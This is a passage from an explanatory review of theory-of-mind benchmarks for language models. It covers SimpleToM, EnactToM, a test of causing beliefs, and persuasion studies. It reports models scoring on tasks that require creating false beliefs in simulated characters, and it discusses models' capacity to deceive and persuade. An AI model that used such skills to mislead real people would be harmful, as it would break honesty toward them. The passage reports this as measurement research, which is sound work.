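A direct test of whether a model tracks beliefs is to give it matched pairs of stories that differ in whether a character can learn the truth. The test is especially useful if the stories convey this in unfamiliar ways. In one of Ullman's unsuccessful attempts to help davinci-003, the hints that John could see where the cat was were that its tail stuck out of the box and that he looked carefully around the room. Pairs should also include misleading cues. Suppose Sam has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and her cousin tells her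 about a *different* bag. A model that tracks what Sam has learned should still answer "chocolate", even though phrases such as "tells her" would lead a model that relies on them to answer "popcorn".

Testing a model on new sequences of events helps to show whether it has learned a general method or memorised a plot. The GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues trained on ToMi had learned only the plots, and it did much worse when they rearranged the same kinds of event. So the newer models' high scores on Slater and colleagues' program-generated stories are better evidence of belief tracking than a perfect score on Sally's story.

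**Consistent answers to different questions** would suggest that the model draws on one record of the belief. Davinci-003's answers were inconsistent. When asked what Sam believes is in the transparent bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. But when the prompt said that she was delighted to have found the bag and asked what she loves eating, it gave "popcorn" 58%. An accidental extra space in the prompt reversed the second answer. The model also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat to the box himself, *thinks* the cat is in the basket, but only a 54% probability that he would *look* there.

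Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model has failed to work out a belief. GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, but it answered correctly when asked which was more likely. Researchers can allow for this by asking the same set of questions about both stories in a matched pair. If the model tracks the actor's belief, its answer to every question should change when the actor's access to the information changes, even if some wordings produce less definite answers than others.

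## Tests that require acting on another's outdated belief

Suppose you watched Anne move the marble, and Sally has just come back into the room. You could help by mentioning the box before she reaches for the basket. To do that, you have to work out that she thinks the marble is in the basket, notice that this matters now, and act on it without being asked what she believes. Most of the tests so far require only the first step, because the model is asked directly about a named actor's belief. Researchers call stating a belief *explicit* or *literal* theory of mind, and using it *applied* or *functional* theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between predicting what someone will do and adapting to it.

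### Three questions about one story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the difference with stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions with two options each:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
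- Mary pays for the chips. Is that reasonable? (Yes.)

All three answers depend on Mary not being able to see into the can. The reader has to infer this because the stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices". Like Sam's belief about the popcorn bag, Mary's belief is false but not outdated. The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and phones that other people can't unlock.

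| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on every question, and most of these models scored far below that when they judged behaviour. GPT-4o called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of the stories, even though its earlier answers implied that the character couldn't have known better. This resembles the true-state error, since the model judges Mary by what the narrator has revealed.

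The last four models in the table, which reason before they answer, did better overall, but unevenly. OpenAI's o1 scored 25 points lower on behaviour than o1-preview, its earlier trial version, and setting o1 to reason harder raised its score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, got the same behaviour score as Claude 3 Opus, which is about a year and a half older.

### Reminding the model of its own answer

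Gu and colleagues then tried several kinds of help. They put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt. They also asked the model to think step by step, with or without an instruction to consider what each person is aware of. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgement score.

| Help given | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-405B (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
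| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and reasoning about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

One story shows why ordinary reasoning helped so little. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and that the neighbour would therefore keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake. With the instruction about awareness, it answered that the neighbour didn't know and would probably offer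 to help.

The reminder supplies the answer and also hints that awareness is relevant. The instruction about awareness gives only the hint, yet it helped GPT-4o more than the reminder did. These models could evidently work out what Mary knew, and mostly needed a cue to do it.

The character in every SimpleToM story, however, is unaware of the hidden fact, so every correct answer and every hint favors treating the character as ignorant. A model that simply became readier to treat people as ignorant would improve just as much. The awareness scores have the same weakness. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model's high score looks more like a habit of answering "no" than an understanding of what the characters know.

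Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a reader can answer them from the facts alone. That is a good reason not to use them on their own, but it doesn't apply when each is paired with a false-belief version of the same story. If a shop assistant told Mary about the mould, all three correct answers would change, so a model that always gave the same answers would fail one of the two versions.

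### Whether the ability is missing or unused

A later study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, considered two explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to behaviour, or they may have it but fail to apply it under ordinary conditions. The researchers gave three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters various kinds of help and measured how much the gap narrowed.

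Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew in 99.4% of SimpleToM stories but predicted behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of its answer about what the character knew raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Without the reminder, briefly training a small set of added parameters on a practice question with its answer raised the score to 37.1%. Combining the two methods raised it to 69.7%. Most of the improvement came from the reminder, which leaves the model unchanged. The study concludes that ordinary scores understate what such models can do. Many errors remained, so the study doesn't rule out that the models also lack some of the ability.

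Adding an answered example to the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to keep the character's ignorance in mind, both scores should have risen. According to the study, some of the gains from examples could reflect the model learning which answers tend to be right.

The gap between "explicit" and "applied" scores was much smaller on OpenToM and DynToM than on SimpleToM. It ranged from 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but never exceeded 8.5 points on OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories, and one model did better on DynToM's "applied" questions. But the OpenToM and DynToM results are weak evidence of how well models use beliefs. OpenToM's "explicit" questions are about a character's attitude, and its "applied" ones are about beliefs that take several steps to infer. DynToM's are about how mental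 states change. Of the benchmarks in the study, only SimpleToM has questions about both awareness and behaviour for the same story.

Even there, the size of the gap depends on the method. When Gu and colleagues had a version of the same Llama model write its answers, it scored 88% on awareness, 39% on behaviour and 55% on judgement. The later study instead compared the probabilities of the answer options and reported 99%, 29% and 26%.

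### EnactToM: household tasks with private information

In SimpleToM the model still only answers questions. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, made it act. Their 300 tasks take place in a simulated home, usually with three agents. Each agent has rooms it can't enter, a small number of messages it can send, and private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. An AI system writes the tasks, and each has to pass several checks:

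1. The system states the goal in PDDL, the planning language that PDDL-MIND also uses, and a planning program looks for a sequence of actions and messages that achieves it.
2. Two language models rate the task, for example on whether every agent is necessary and whether the private information gives away a plan. Both have to accept it.
3. Agents attempt the task with everybody's private information revealed to all. If they still fail, the researchers discard the task, because something other than who knows what must be making it hard.

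The last check matters a great deal. Without it, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information.

A model completes a task if the objects end up in the required state. Afterwards, each agent answers direct questions about the others, such as what another agent would report about a cabinet. These answers don't affect whether the task counts as complete.

Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder of two sets, they passed the belief questions far more often than they completed the tasks. On average, they passed the questions in 45.0% of single attempts and completed the tasks in 5.2%. They passed the questions all three times for 16% of the tasks, but no model completed any task all three times. Comparing that zero with the 45.0% would exaggerate the gap, because the zero counts only tasks completed in all three attempts, while the 45.0% counts single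 attempts.

It nearly disappears on the standard set. Here are the single-attempt scores for the four models with complete results.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Standard questions (%) | Hard tasks (%) | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

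Both Gemini models completed standard tasks more often than they passed the questions about them. A general inability to use beliefs that the models can state should make completion rates lower than question scores in both sets. The gap in the hard set may instead come from how Juneja and colleagues produced it. They gave the task-writing system example tasks to learn from, and 90% of these were ones that current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. An appendix also describes accepting a task only if a model failed it with partial information and completed it with full information. Selecting tasks that models fail to complete, without also selecting for hard questions, will lower completion rates relative to question scores. The zero completion rate on the hard set is therefore partly a result of the design. It also seems to be based on about 40 tasks, judging by the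 percentages and error bars, so a true rate of several percent is possible.

In one recorded attempt, a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only agent 0 knows this, and it can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 guesses cabinet 40 and tells agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 0 spends 15 turns on its own jobs before it mentions cabinet 43, and by then agent 2 has put the frame in the wrong place and the attempt is nearly over. Agent 0 didn't act as if its partners lacked the information. Juneja and colleagues checked 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems of this general kind.

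Some of their examples are not clearly about beliefs. In another task, agent 3 can send messages only to agent 1. It tries to write to agent 0, learns that it can't, sends agent 1 a message about something less important, and then tries agent 0 again. The second attempt shows that agent 3 has lost track of its own situation, whatever it thinks the others know.

### Making somebody believe something

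Slater and colleagues reversed the usual test by giving the model a belief to bring about, rather than a story from which to report Sally's belief. One goal requires Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. A good plan is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have observed, so Olivia ends up with an outdated belief.

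Of the 600 tasks, 440 have false-belief goals and 160 have true-belief goals. Some combine two or three goals, and some are about what one person thinks another believes. Forty people recruited online also did 15 tasks each by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The last column of the table gives the scores on the matched stories described earlier, where the model only answers questions.

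| | Causing true beliefs (%) | Causing false beliefs (%) | Answering questions about false beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| People | 89 | 55 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88 | under 1 | 10 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people, and only on false beliefs. The people had passed two practice tasks, but they had one attempt at each real task and received a flat payment, so a more motivated group might do better. Their performance also varied less than the models' across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception.

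Claude 3 Haiku's scores suggest that the true-belief goals need little theory of mind. It matched GPT-5 on them but achieved only one of the 440 false-belief goals. The characters all start in the same room, so a model that arranges the world as the goal describes while they watch will often give them the right beliefs without considering what they can see. To create a false belief, a model has to time a change so that a character doesn't see it.

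Slater and colleagues see the advantage for true beliefs as a good sign, because it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But the advantage was only 8 points for GPT-5, compared with 35 for people, so it may shrink further as models improve. It also reflects how hard the tasks are rather than any reluctance to deceive. The goals came without motives, and the test did not measure whether a model would choose to mislead anyone.

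The last column shows that not every model has a gap between answering and acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered well and acted poorly, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. GPT-5 achieved 74 of the 102 false-belief goals whose matched questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. Acting is also easier in one way, because an agent can choose a short, simple sequence of events, while a reader has to follow the one in the story.

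### Telling the explanations apart

A low score on an applied question may only mean that the scenario allows more than one sensible answer. Mary, for example, might shake the can and hear something odd. To guard against this, Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three annotators agreed that one of two actions fits a person who doesn't know the hidden fact and the other fits a person who does. Fewer than a third of the generated stories passed. People who answered questions on 50 of them were fairly consistent across the three kinds of question, and rewording the judgement question never raised the three main models' scores above 30%. A few doubtful items remain. In one, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker expects him to "enthusiastically accept" an invitation to a volleyball tournament. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response included the fair objection that nobody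 should assume enthusiasm, whatever they know about the bite. EnactToM and the test by Slater and colleagues largely avoid this problem by accepting any sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Beliefs are harder to separate from planning in those two tests. EnactToM's full-information run shows that agents can handle the objects and rooms, but it also removes the need to decide what to tell whom. That decision is hard in itself. When the private information included instructions on how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. In Slater and colleagues' test, the matched questions show whether a model can follow beliefs when it has nothing to plan. The true-belief goals are a weaker control, because they usually need less careful timing. A closer control would use photographs, as Zaitchik did. The goal could be to have a photograph that shows the laptop in the break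 room when the laptop is in reception, which takes the same kind of plan but involves nobody's beliefs.

The remaining explanation is that models don't consider a belief unless something prompts them to. An experiment on persuasion fits this well. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, introduced a game in which a model must infer what someone believes and wants in order to persuade them. The later *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* has a persuader choose which facts to reveal so that a listener picks one of three policy proposals. Models excelled when they were told what the listener knew and valued, but fell below chance when they had to ask or infer it. People did moderately well in both conditions. Putting the listener's beliefs in the prompt works much like SimpleToM's reminder. Models can use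 a belief they are given but have trouble when they must decide for themselves to find it out.

EnactToM could test this directly by asking its belief questions before every turn instead of after the task. If each agent kept its answers in view, an agent like the one that knew about cabinet 43 would have to state that its partners didn't know. If it then told them in time, its original mistake was failing to consider what they knew. If it still used its message on something else, the problem would be planning. A second group of agents should answer equally long questions about the furniture, to check whether any pause for thought helps as much.
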